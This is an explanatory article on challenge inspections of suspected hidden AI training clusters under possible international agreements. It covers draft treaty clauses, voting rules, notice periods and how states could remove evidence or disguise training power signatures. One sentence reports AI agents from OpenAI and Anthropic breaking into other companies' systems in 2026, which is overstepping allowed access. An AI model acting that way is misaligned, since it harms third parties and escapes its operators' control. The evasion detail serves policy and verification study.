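# Challenge inspections of suspected AI facilities

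## What a challenge inspection is and why AI agreements might need one

A challenge inspection is an inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, made at the request of one party to an agreement. The idea comes from arms control, where states that distrusted each other signed treaties on chemical weapons, missiles and nuclear tests and needed a way to check buildings that nobody had listed. No AI agreement in force gives parties the right to request one, but several published drafts do, mostly in a form taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose own provision no state has ever used.

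Suppose states A and B have promised not to train AI models above a certain size. Each has given the other a list of its large data centres, and monitoring equipment runs at all the listed sites. Satellite images then show A an unlisted warehouse in one of B's industrial towns, with a new power line and a row of cooling units on the roof. An engineer who has left B tells A's intelligence service that B is training a prohibited model inside. B says the building is a cold store for food, which would explain both the power line and the cooling. If the agreement includes a right of challenge inspection, A can demand that inspectors be allowed to examine the warehouse on short notice. Without that right, A can take B's word, publicly accuse B using intelligence it may not want to reveal, or stop keeping the promise itself.

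### Visits of other kinds

Most inspections under arms control treaties are routine inspections, which are scheduled or randomly chosen visits to sites that the inspected state has declared. Random selection makes these visits somewhat unpredictable, but inspectors can choose only from the declared sites, so an undeclared warehouse would never be selected.

B might also invite A's experts to the warehouse voluntarily. An innocent state that wants to clear its name quickly has good reason to do so, but B would choose the date, the route and the rooms, and a guilty B would wait until it had hidden the evidence. A challenge inspection also differs from an investigation after an incident, because A requests it without knowing whether anything happened, and the building may turn out to be an ordinary cold store. When OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other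 companies' systems, everyone knew that something had happened, and the open questions were how and why.

A raid by a domestic regulator looks the most similar, because it can also come without warning. But B's regulator answers to B's government, which is the suspect in this example, and it can use B's courts and police to force a door or seize a server. International inspectors are independent of B's government, but they have no such powers and can enter the warehouse only if B lets them in. The rules about refusal therefore matter as much as the right to request an inspection.

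### What negotiators have to settle

Negotiators who want an agreement to allow challenge inspections must first decide who may request them. They can give that right to every party, or reserve it for a council or technical secretariat that acts on a party's complaint. Giving it to every party lets a small state challenge a large one, but it also lets a hostile state harass a rival with repeated demands.

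The request must also contain evidence. A's evidence comes partly from the engineer and partly from national technical means, the usual treaty phrase for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems. Requiring A to present this evidence protects B from inspections requested without specific grounds for suspicion. But it may also force A to reveal how sharp its satellite images are or who the engineer is, so A may prefer not to request an inspection.

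A council may also have the power to stop the request. Under an approval vote, an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, while under a blocking vote it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. The difference matters because many governments would rather abstain than offend either side. If a council of twenty needs eleven votes to approve or block an inspection, and eight members support A's request, five oppose it and seven abstain, the request fails under the approval rule but goes ahead under the blocking rule.

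The notice period is the time between B being told that inspectors are coming and their arrival, normally at a point of entry, the airport or port where they must enter the country. The time until they get into the building should be counted separately. If inspectors land twelve hours after notice and then argue at the gate for four days, the notice period was twelve hours, but B has had four and a half days in which it could remove or destroy evidence, which is called sanitization. To limit this, an agreement can provide for exit monitoring, which means watching or searching the people and vehicles that leave the site between the request and the inspection.

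Whether a notice period is short enough depends on two other lengths of time. The removal time is how long B needs to remove a given kind of evidence, and the completion time is how long the hidden site needs to finish the prohibited training run. If the inspection procedure takes longer than the removal time, B can remove that evidence before inspectors arrive, and if it takes longer than the completion time, B may already have its model by then.

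The perimeter is the agreed boundary of the area that inspectors may examine. A will want it to cover the whole industrial estate, in case B moves the servers next door. B will want it to cover only the warehouse, because some neighbouring firms have secrets unrelated to AI.

The parties need a rule on how much inspectors may see inside the perimeter. The usual compromise is managed access, under which the host may cover or withhold sensitive items as long as inspectors can still determine whether it is complying. B might let inspectors count machines and read the electricity meter but cover the screens and forbid copying files. Theft is an acute worry in AI because a trained model is a set of numbers that fits on a portable drive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed,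 surveys only verification methods that might keep models, data and code confidential.

The last choice is how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that other parties could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach. These rules give B a reason to admit inspectors only if refusing has consequences. The parties might suspend B's benefits, withdraw from the agreement, or take the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council is a weak threat against the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because each holds a veto there.

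### Compute thresholds, chips and undeclared clusters

Developers train AI models by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is a FLOP total set in law, above which different rules can apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are subject to extra duties.

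Ordinary computers are far too slow for such totals, so developers use specialised AI chips and link thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. Analysts count the chips in H100-equivalents, one unit being as much computing power as one H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. The H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If a cluster sustains 40% of that peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the number of chips that B needs for a 10²⁵ FLOP run is

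10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200.

Those chips draw around 4.5 megawatts (about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling), about as much as a medium-sized factory might use. B can halve the number of chips by taking twice as long. The result is within the scope of Baker and colleagues' survey, which covers thousands of high-end chips running for several months and so excludes university laboratories and small firms.

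A limit on the number of operations a model may use is only a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed under the limit would not settle whether the rule addressed the risk that worried its drafters. But compliance with a compute rule is much easier to inspect than compliance with a rule about what a model can do, because computing requires chips, which occupy a building and use electricity.

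An undeclared cluster is one that its owner has not reported to the other parties. It may be outside the territory of the state that uses it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. If B had rented its cluster in a third country, a right to inspect sites in B would not help A unless that country had also joined the agreement.

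### Why monitors at declared sites cannot settle the matter

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task has two parts, which are accounting for everything that happens in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The warehouse falls under the last part. A network tap that records traffic between chips, or a power sensor on a server rack, only yields data about the machines it is attached to. Clean reports from a hundred listed sites would therefore not show whether B has another, unlisted site.

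Monitoring can provide a clue. If B declared 50,000 chips and inspectors count 46,000, then 4,000 chips are somewhere else, though the count doesn't show A where. Counting can't detect chips that were never recorded, whether B smuggled them in or made them at home. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy under licence as it tried to build out its own. US export records would not show where Chinese-made chips went.

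Chips that reported on their own use wherever they were would narrow the gap. Baker and colleagues see promise in such security features, but they list unsolved technical problems and add that states might have to replace chips already in service. Their other methods rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These can reveal a hidden site, and the engineer in the example is a kind of whistleblower. But Baker and colleagues judge their effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would find it hard to verify the results of national intelligence. A may be sure of what its satellites and its source have shown it, but the other members of the agreement have only A's word against B's. A visit by an international team would give them a finding that did not come from A.

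An agreement therefore benefits most from a right to challenge inspections when states' intelligence is good enough to identify a suspicious building but not to establish what is inside. If satellites and informants could prove beyond dispute what was running in any building, A could publish the proof without an inspection. If clusters were so easy to hide that nobody noticed the warehouse, A would not know where to send inspectors. A cluster of a few thousand chips, with the power demand of a factory, plausibly falls between these extremes.

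### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives any state or international body the right to inspect an AI facility. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on the parties' own reports.

The United States and China have gone only as far as agreeing, during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced both governments' wording, and neither version mentions verification. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI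 cooperation and competition* (2026). A could perhaps use such a channel to ask B about a warehouse, but it would have no right to inspect the site.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Inspectors could do little to verify such a rule, because a visit to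 a command post cannot establish that an officer will be making the decisions there next month.

A fourth Trump-Xi meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but there was little sign that the two leaders would discuss inspections. Trump had declared that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and even a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries was progressing slowly because US officials disagreed about it, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported.

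The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No foreign government is a party to it, and it gives no state a right to inspect anything. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment writes that nothing in the text legally compels the signers to do anything. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and the former negotiator says a government lawyer would strike out both words.

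The most direct official support for international verification has come from governments other than the United States and China. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The United States and China had not signed at the launch, and the call is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Six days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a speech proposing a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported.

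Støre and Balakrishnan both took as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared, so the founders of a similar AI agency would still have to decide whether its inspectors could visit undeclared sites, such as warehouses.

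## Challenge inspections in draft AI agreements

One published draft agreement contains a detailed right to inspect undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It defines this as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary, and all four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. They concede that no government yet has the political will to adopt the text. They also call many of its numbers guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to add.

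### What inspectors would look for

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training by compute. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement if that training uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers may do runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP, but they must report them beforehand, open their code and data to review, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission.

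The upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act, and many developers had already passed it by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models exceed the limit. They set it low because nobody can predict which abilities a run of a given size will produce, and because better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run at the limit two years from now could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Because of this progress, they would also ban research into more efficient training.

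The rule about hardware matters more to an inspector. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared and that other parties can monitor. Governments have 120 days to find such clusters and, where necessary, move them. Inspectors who counted more than 16 H100-equivalents in B's warehouse would therefore have found a breach, whatever the chips had been computing and even if they were idle. Scher and colleagues expect anyone who gets inside a large data centre to recognise it at once from the server racks and cooling equipment. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would be much harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to reconstruct past computations from records that B controls, and B would have to show them more of its code.

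### From a suspicion to a visit

Under Article X, a party can request a challenge inspection when there is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Scher and colleagues expect much of this information to come from national intelligence and whistleblowers. Parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide sites from them. They would also have to protect people who report violations and offer them asylum.

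The request goes to the coalition's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council can also act without a request, based on analysis by the coalition's technical staff. It may ask for more information, drop the matter or call for an inspection, which requires consensus. The suspected state then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, other parties may surveil the site, and officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles as they leave.

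The inspected state and the requesting state must both accept the inspectors, and the technical staff keep lists of approved people. Inspectors may report to the Council only information relevant to the agreement. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the Council can change this limit by consensus.

The 24-hour rule is stricter than a notice period of the same length, because it covers the time until inspectors get into the site, so time spent arguing at the gate would use up B's 24 hours. It may also be practical, since American and Chinese inspectors would already be working at declared data centres in both countries, and some could probably reach the warehouse by road. But Scher and colleagues do not define the perimeter, so B could open the warehouse on time and keep the building next door shut. They also do not specify whose officials may search departing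 vehicles, so the literal wording would allow B to use its own.

A could also start with a complaint under Article XI, notifying B, the Council and the coalition's director-general of its concern. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to give an explanation. If the explanation doesn't satisfy A, A can ask the Council for help, including an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose five because developments in computing spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

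### Whether inspectors would arrive in time

Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the two thresholds, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. They also rated how much various methods would help other states find hidden clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Physical inspections |
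|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | somewhat useful | very useful |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | no use | very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | no use | somewhat useful |

If A complains first and waits the full five days, inspectors enter the warehouse on the sixth day at the earliest, even if the Council decides instantly. One H100-equivalent would need 11,691 days to perform 10²⁴ operations on these assumptions, so the smallest cluster that could finish a prohibited run within six days has

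11,691 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,950 chips.

B's warehouse, with 3,200 chips, would need less than four days. It would need about nine days at 40% of peak speed in the number format more common in training.

Article X lets A save the five days by going straight to the Council. If the Council agreed at once, only a cluster of about 11,700 chips or more could finish a training run at the threshold within the 24 hours that B has to open the site. Sites that large are the ones other states can find most reliably from satellite images and power use, so the 24-hour limit fits the training threshold reasonably well.

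The weak point is that the Council has no deadline for its deliberation. If its members deliberated for two weeks, a cluster of about 780 chips, which satellites could easily miss, would have time to finish its run. A would have no right to search vehicles leaving the site in that time, since that right begins only when the Council calls for the inspection. Inspectors who came after the run could still report the undeclared chips as a breach, but B might already have copied the model to other sites.

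### A veto for each power

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled Article X on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote its provision that any member state may request an inspection anywhere on another's territory. But Article X requires every Council member to agree to an inspection, whereas the convention lets one go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. The United States and China are both members of the Article X Council, so either can block an inspection on its own soil, in an allied country, or at a cluster its companies rent abroad.

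The United States and China also have the most reason to suspect each other. Scher and colleagues call the worry about hidden chips "particularly acute between major powers", and they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If American intelligence traced some of those chips to an undeclared building, China could block an inspection without breaking the agreement.

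Even if China agreed to an inspection, it could still reject the inspectors. The lists of approved people would reduce this risk if a government had to accept anyone it had already approved, but the draft has no such rule.

If the draft copied the convention's blocking vote, which requires three quarters of the council, both members of its two-member council would have to vote to stop an inspection. The requesting state would not vote against its own request, so every request from Washington or Beijing would go ahead. Excluding the suspected state from the vote would have the same effect, because the accuser would decide alone. With only these two members, the choice is between a mutual veto and an automatic right for each to inspect the other. A neutral majority is possible only on a larger council, and under the consensus rule each new member would add another veto.

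The best argument for the veto is that neither power may be willing to sign without it. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that during talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal. An automatic right to inspect AI sites could meet the same resistance, and an agreement without both powers would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

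The veto also weakens inspections less than it appears to, because a government determined to keep inspectors out can do so under any voting rule. But under an automatic right, B breaks the agreement by refusing an inspection, and A can point to the breach. Under consensus, B is entitled to withhold its agreement in the Council, and an innocent B might do so to protect military secrets. A would learn little from the vote and could not call it a violation.

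Requiring consensus therefore probably makes the draft easier to sign, but it leaves Article X useful mainly against countries that neither power wants to protect. Negotiators might compromise by using the annual limit to give each power a few automatic inspections a year, while still requiring consensus for the rest.

### Force without a vote

The draft has a much looser rule for attacks than for inspections. Under Article XII, a state with "credible evidence" that another is working towards superintelligence may take Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues describe these as a last resort, to follow sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council except in an emergency. But the state does not need the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and decides by consensus, so an attacker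 with a seat could block any finding against itself.

A could therefore bomb B's warehouse on its own judgement but could not send inspectors there without B's agreement. Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think it deters violations, and it might persuade B to accept an inspection. If both states are nuclear powers, however, A may not dare to carry out the threat, and B may doubt that it would. If A did attack, it might destroy a building that an inspection would have shown to be a cold store. Baker and colleagues recommend more caution about enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any verification tool that can also enforce the rules.

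### Showing the evidence to the suspect

A also has to decide how much to tell the Council, because B, the government it suspects, has a seat there. The Council considers "the information at hand" before it calls for an inspection, so if A wants to persuade the members, it has to show its evidence to B too. B could then learn from the evidence and still block the inspection.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires the coalition's technical staff to keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. But the staff must also give the United States and China all the information they receive, unfiltered, with no exception for whistleblowers. An engineer who reported a hidden Chinese cluster could not tell from the text whether his name would reach Beijing. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes priority. Until they did, a careful engineer would go to A's intelligence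 service instead.

### Twenty inspections a year

The annual limit does little to protect the United States and China as long as each has a veto, since they can already refuse every inspection. The limit matters more to countries outside the Council, which have no vote and could otherwise face repeated inspections whenever both powers agreed.

Twenty inspections a year is far more than the superpowers discussed in 1963, but far fewer than Scher and colleagues' plan for finding chips would involve. Ten days into the plan, international teams would be investigating every site with especially high or unusual power use. These include aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case a government has secretly converted them into data centres. In China, the world's largest aluminium producer, visits to smelters alone could use up the year's allowance. Negotiators could count some of these visits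 under Article V, on declaring and consolidating chips, which obliges parties to give inspectors "timely access" to relevant facilities. However, the 24-hour deadline would not apply to those visits.

A standing inspection system can become large. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. MIRI's limit of 20 would apply only to challenge inspections, not to routine visits to declared data centres.

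### A warning system with managed access

Daley's own proposal is less demanding. The United States and China could train models of any size, but they would have to declare in advance every run above an agreed amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. Laws in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would request managed access when the evidence pointed to a violation. The parties would agree beforehand which breaches counted as significant and what the consequences would be.

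Under this arrangement the secretariat makes the request, so A would not have to accuse B in public or show anyone its satellite images. A gap between B's inventory and the chips that monitors could find might be enough to justify a request, although the secretariat would still need other evidence to connect the missing chips with a particular warehouse. If joint control meant that both governments had to approve each request, either could again veto it.

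Daley presents this as a demanding test case, not a model to implement directly. His main worry is that solving one verification problem makes another worse. He starts from an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access a state needs to judge a rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Limiting access protects secrets but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from whatever they see, so managed access might become less safe over time. B could let inspectors read the electricity meter and photograph the racks, and later find that A had used software to infer far more than B meant to reveal.

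Later in the article, published in War on the Rocks, he compares AI computing with biotechnology. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the surrounding plant may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. He says AI computing fits awkwardly between biotechnology and technologies that are easier to distinguish from civilian industry, because a training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips. Under a warning system, inspectors could easily count those chips but would need records to tell an undeclared training run from lawful computing. MIRI's ban on undeclared clusters avoids that problem but would regulate every owner of more than 16 H100s.

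Daley adds that both sides gain from mutual warning only while neither expects a small lead in AI to become permanent. A government that thought it was about to win lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival and the strongest motive to hide a cluster. The bargain is therefore weakest when A would most need an inspection.

### Auditors who stay

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a different approach, which it calls whole-lab inspections. Human auditors would monitor everything that happens inside the leading American and Chinese laboratories so that both countries could slow AI development together. According to the article, the auditors could easily spot prohibited training or research, partly because most AI companies already record their employees' screens.

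Permanent auditors would remove the problem of notice, because they would already be in the building. They could also see research that uses few chips, which an inspector counting machines would miss. But the two governments can send them only to laboratories they know about. Auditors might notice that a group of senior engineers had left, or that a company was using results from experiments it had not run on its own machines. Either would be good grounds for a challenge inspection elsewhere, but the auditors would have no right to enter the other site themselves.

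The Alva Myrdal Centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is such a hybrid. It combines continuous monitoring of declared sites with the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to request an inspection and a US-Soviet missile treaty's promise not to interfere with satellites.

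### When the right would begin

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt all of this at once, so they sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and limited sharing of information. In the second stage, the two governments would tell each other every year, in confidence, where their data centres are and how large, and would give advance notice of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips. Article X would take effect only in the fourth stage. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, also allows that governments might prefer smaller steps first. The talks and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 belong near the start of the path that Scher and colleagues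 describe.

In the second stage, A would have a list of B's data centres but no right to check a site missing from it. Daley's warning system resembles that stage because it also relies on advance notice of large training runs, but it already includes managed access. Under his system, inspectors could ask about the warehouse before the two powers had agreed to any limits, provided B was willing to let them in.

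## How quickly evidence of AI training can be removed

If A gets its inspection, the inspectors' findings will depend on what B has had time to delete or carry away. Suppose the warehouse is larger than A thought and held 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day of the request. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site of this size would draw about 10 megawatts and fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. They wanted to find the size at which each way of enforcing an AI agreement stops working.

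Traces of uranium can survive a thorough cleaning, but computing leaves no such residue. The record of what the chips did exists only as data, which the inspected party can delete within minutes. The machines weigh many tonnes and take longer to remove, so inspectors who arrive too late to recover the data may still find the machines.

### Memory and files

During a training run, the best evidence is in the chips' memory. By the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft, an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a hall of 10,000 holds 800 terabytes, including the current state of the model. This memory needs constant power, and its contents fade within seconds or minutes of a shutdown. Any new job also overwrites them, so only inspectors already in the room would see the run.

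The model itself lasts longer, because operators save it to disk, usually many times during a run. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in current models, the adjustable numbers that training sets, at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill 2 terabytes. Over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster, copying that file would take

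2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (25 × 10⁹) = 640 seconds,

or about 11 minutes. No notice period measured in hours can keep the model in the building.

Deleting the original can be quicker still. Many operators encrypt their disks, and destroying the key makes an encrypted disk unreadable, however much data it holds. Staff at a well-run site could therefore probably remove stored weights and logs within minutes. Inspectors who arrive a day later are likely to recover them only if the inspected party was careless.

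Careless operators would leave a lot of evidence. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue the traces that each stage of AI development produces, as a guide for criminal investigators. Training generates intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints), settings, measurements of progress, code and records of transfers between machines. Preparing the data leaves half-processed files. Running any program also leaves traces in the operating system, and these can remain after the others are gone.

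It is less clear how treaty inspectors could use the remaining evidence. Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators can obtain a model and its checkpoints with established techniques, but would need new ones to work out from them what the developers meant the model to do. The questions they consider about training concern sabotage, criminal purpose, memorised copyright material and theft, not how much computation a run used, which an inspector enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must know. A complete log would allow an estimate, but a fragment might be consistent with both a run of 10²³ FLOP and one of 10²⁵.

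Police can also seize a disk, and treaty inspectors normally can't. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) starts from this difference, distinguishing investigators with full access, who can collect the model's internals, from those who can reach only the deployed system and get logs and prompts but no weights or training data. In its worked example, a regulator starts with reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to provide. Under managed access, inspectors in B's warehouse would be closer to the regulator's position than to the police's. Article X of the draft does not settle whether they could copy a disk.

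A model found elsewhere might still provide some evidence. *TranScope* (2026) describes measuring how a processor behaves while running a model to distinguish text that resembles the training data from text that does not. The test requires a copy of the model and gives evidence only about the training data, so it could not show which data hall a training run took place in.

No published experiment appears to have tested the case that matters most to A, in which one team clears a data hall and a second team then has a day inside to work out what ran there.

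### The chips and racks

Moving the chips is physical labour, so the time it takes depends on how many people B can put to work. If each server holds eight chips and weighs 130 kilograms, and each rack holds four servers, the hall contains 1,250 servers in about 313 racks. The servers alone weigh about 163 tonnes. At 20 racks per lorry, B needs 16 loads.

Nobody appears to have published a timed removal of a cluster this size, so the labour figure is a guess: one to four person-hours to disconnect each server, take it out of the hall and load it. The table shows how many people would have to be at work at all times to clear the hall in three periods: the 24 hours that B has under Article X, the five days it has to answer a complaint, and the 24 days that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed for disputes over access.

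| Time available | At 1 person-hour per server | At 4 person-hours per server |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 52 people | 208 people |
| 5 days | 10 people | 42 people |
| 24 days | 2 people | 9 people |

With eight-hour shifts, B would need three times as many workers in total. A government that had rehearsed might manage the job in 24 hours, although 200 people would get in each other's way in a hall of 2,000 square metres. An ordinary removals crew could do it in five days. Over 24 days, the chips would be hardly more difficult to remove than the files.

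The draft allows 16 undeclared H100-equivalents, which is two of these servers, so B has to remove the other 1,248.

B also has to get the racks past the gate. One rack holds 32 chips, so a lorry carrying a single rack already exceeds the limit. B could not pass off the load as routine business, because Scher and colleagues require 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and forbid parties to destroy chips without supervision, even broken ones. Exit monitoring may therefore matter more than a few hours' difference in the notice period, provided that the people searching the lorries do not work for B. It would do little to stop B from sending the model out over a network.

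Moving the chips out by lorry before an inspection also interrupts B's training, which cannot resume until they reach another building with 10 megawatts to spare. B would have to prepare that second site in advance, and other states could discover it too.

### The empty hall

B would find it much harder to remove the power and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a hall of 10,000 chips to have rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building of that size would not normally have so much cooling equipment. Among US commercial buildings, 3% of those up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Dismantling the towers and transformers would be a construction job, probably lasting weeks, and much of it would happen outdoors, where satellites could see it.

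Inspectors in the emptied hall could establish that someone had installed a power supply of about 10 megawatts and enough cooling to remove the same amount of heat. Marks on the floor and the remaining cables might show how densely the equipment stood. Inspectors could also test B's explanation, because a cold store needs insulated rooms and refrigeration. If the building has neither, the explanation is false.

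Inspectors could not establish what the equipment was. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A closed mine might leave behind a similar hall. Even if inspectors were certain that the hall had held AI chips, they would not know whether the chips had been used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

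Under the draft, an empty hall is not a breach, because Article V concerns chips and B no longer has any there. A would suspect a violation but be unable to prove it, and other states would watch B's building from then on. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring parties to declare every building with more than a certain amount of power and cooling, whatever it contains. An undeclared hall would then be a violation even after B had emptied it. The drawback is that owners of smelters and mines would also have to fill in a form.

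### Records and people outside the site

Some evidence is held outside the warehouse, such as the electricity supplier's records of consumption. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share such data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. A steady load of 10 megawatts that stopped on the day of A's request would be hard to reconcile with B's claim that the building is a cold store still in use.

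Ordinary electricity bills would not show that the load was training, but training does have a recognisable pattern of power use. In a large run, the chips compute and then exchange results in step, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility's power use and wrote software to track this rhythm. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the software detected at least 96% of the runs that an operator had not tried to disguise.

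They also tested eight forms of disguise. One hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, the same disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Billing meters commonly take one about every 15 minutes, which averages out the rhythm. Somebody would therefore have to install a fast meter before the run began, which is possible at a declared site but unlikely at a warehouse nobody knew about.

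Methods for detecting training can also make errors on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) re-tests a method, published by Gargiulo and Kulp, that distinguishes training from other work by the electric current flowing to a chip. On the original recordings, the re-test reached 91% accuracy, against the 97% first reported. On new recordings, a version that Gargiulo and Kulp had hardened against evasion labelled every declared sample of prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, as training, so inspectors who relied on it would have accused an honest operator.

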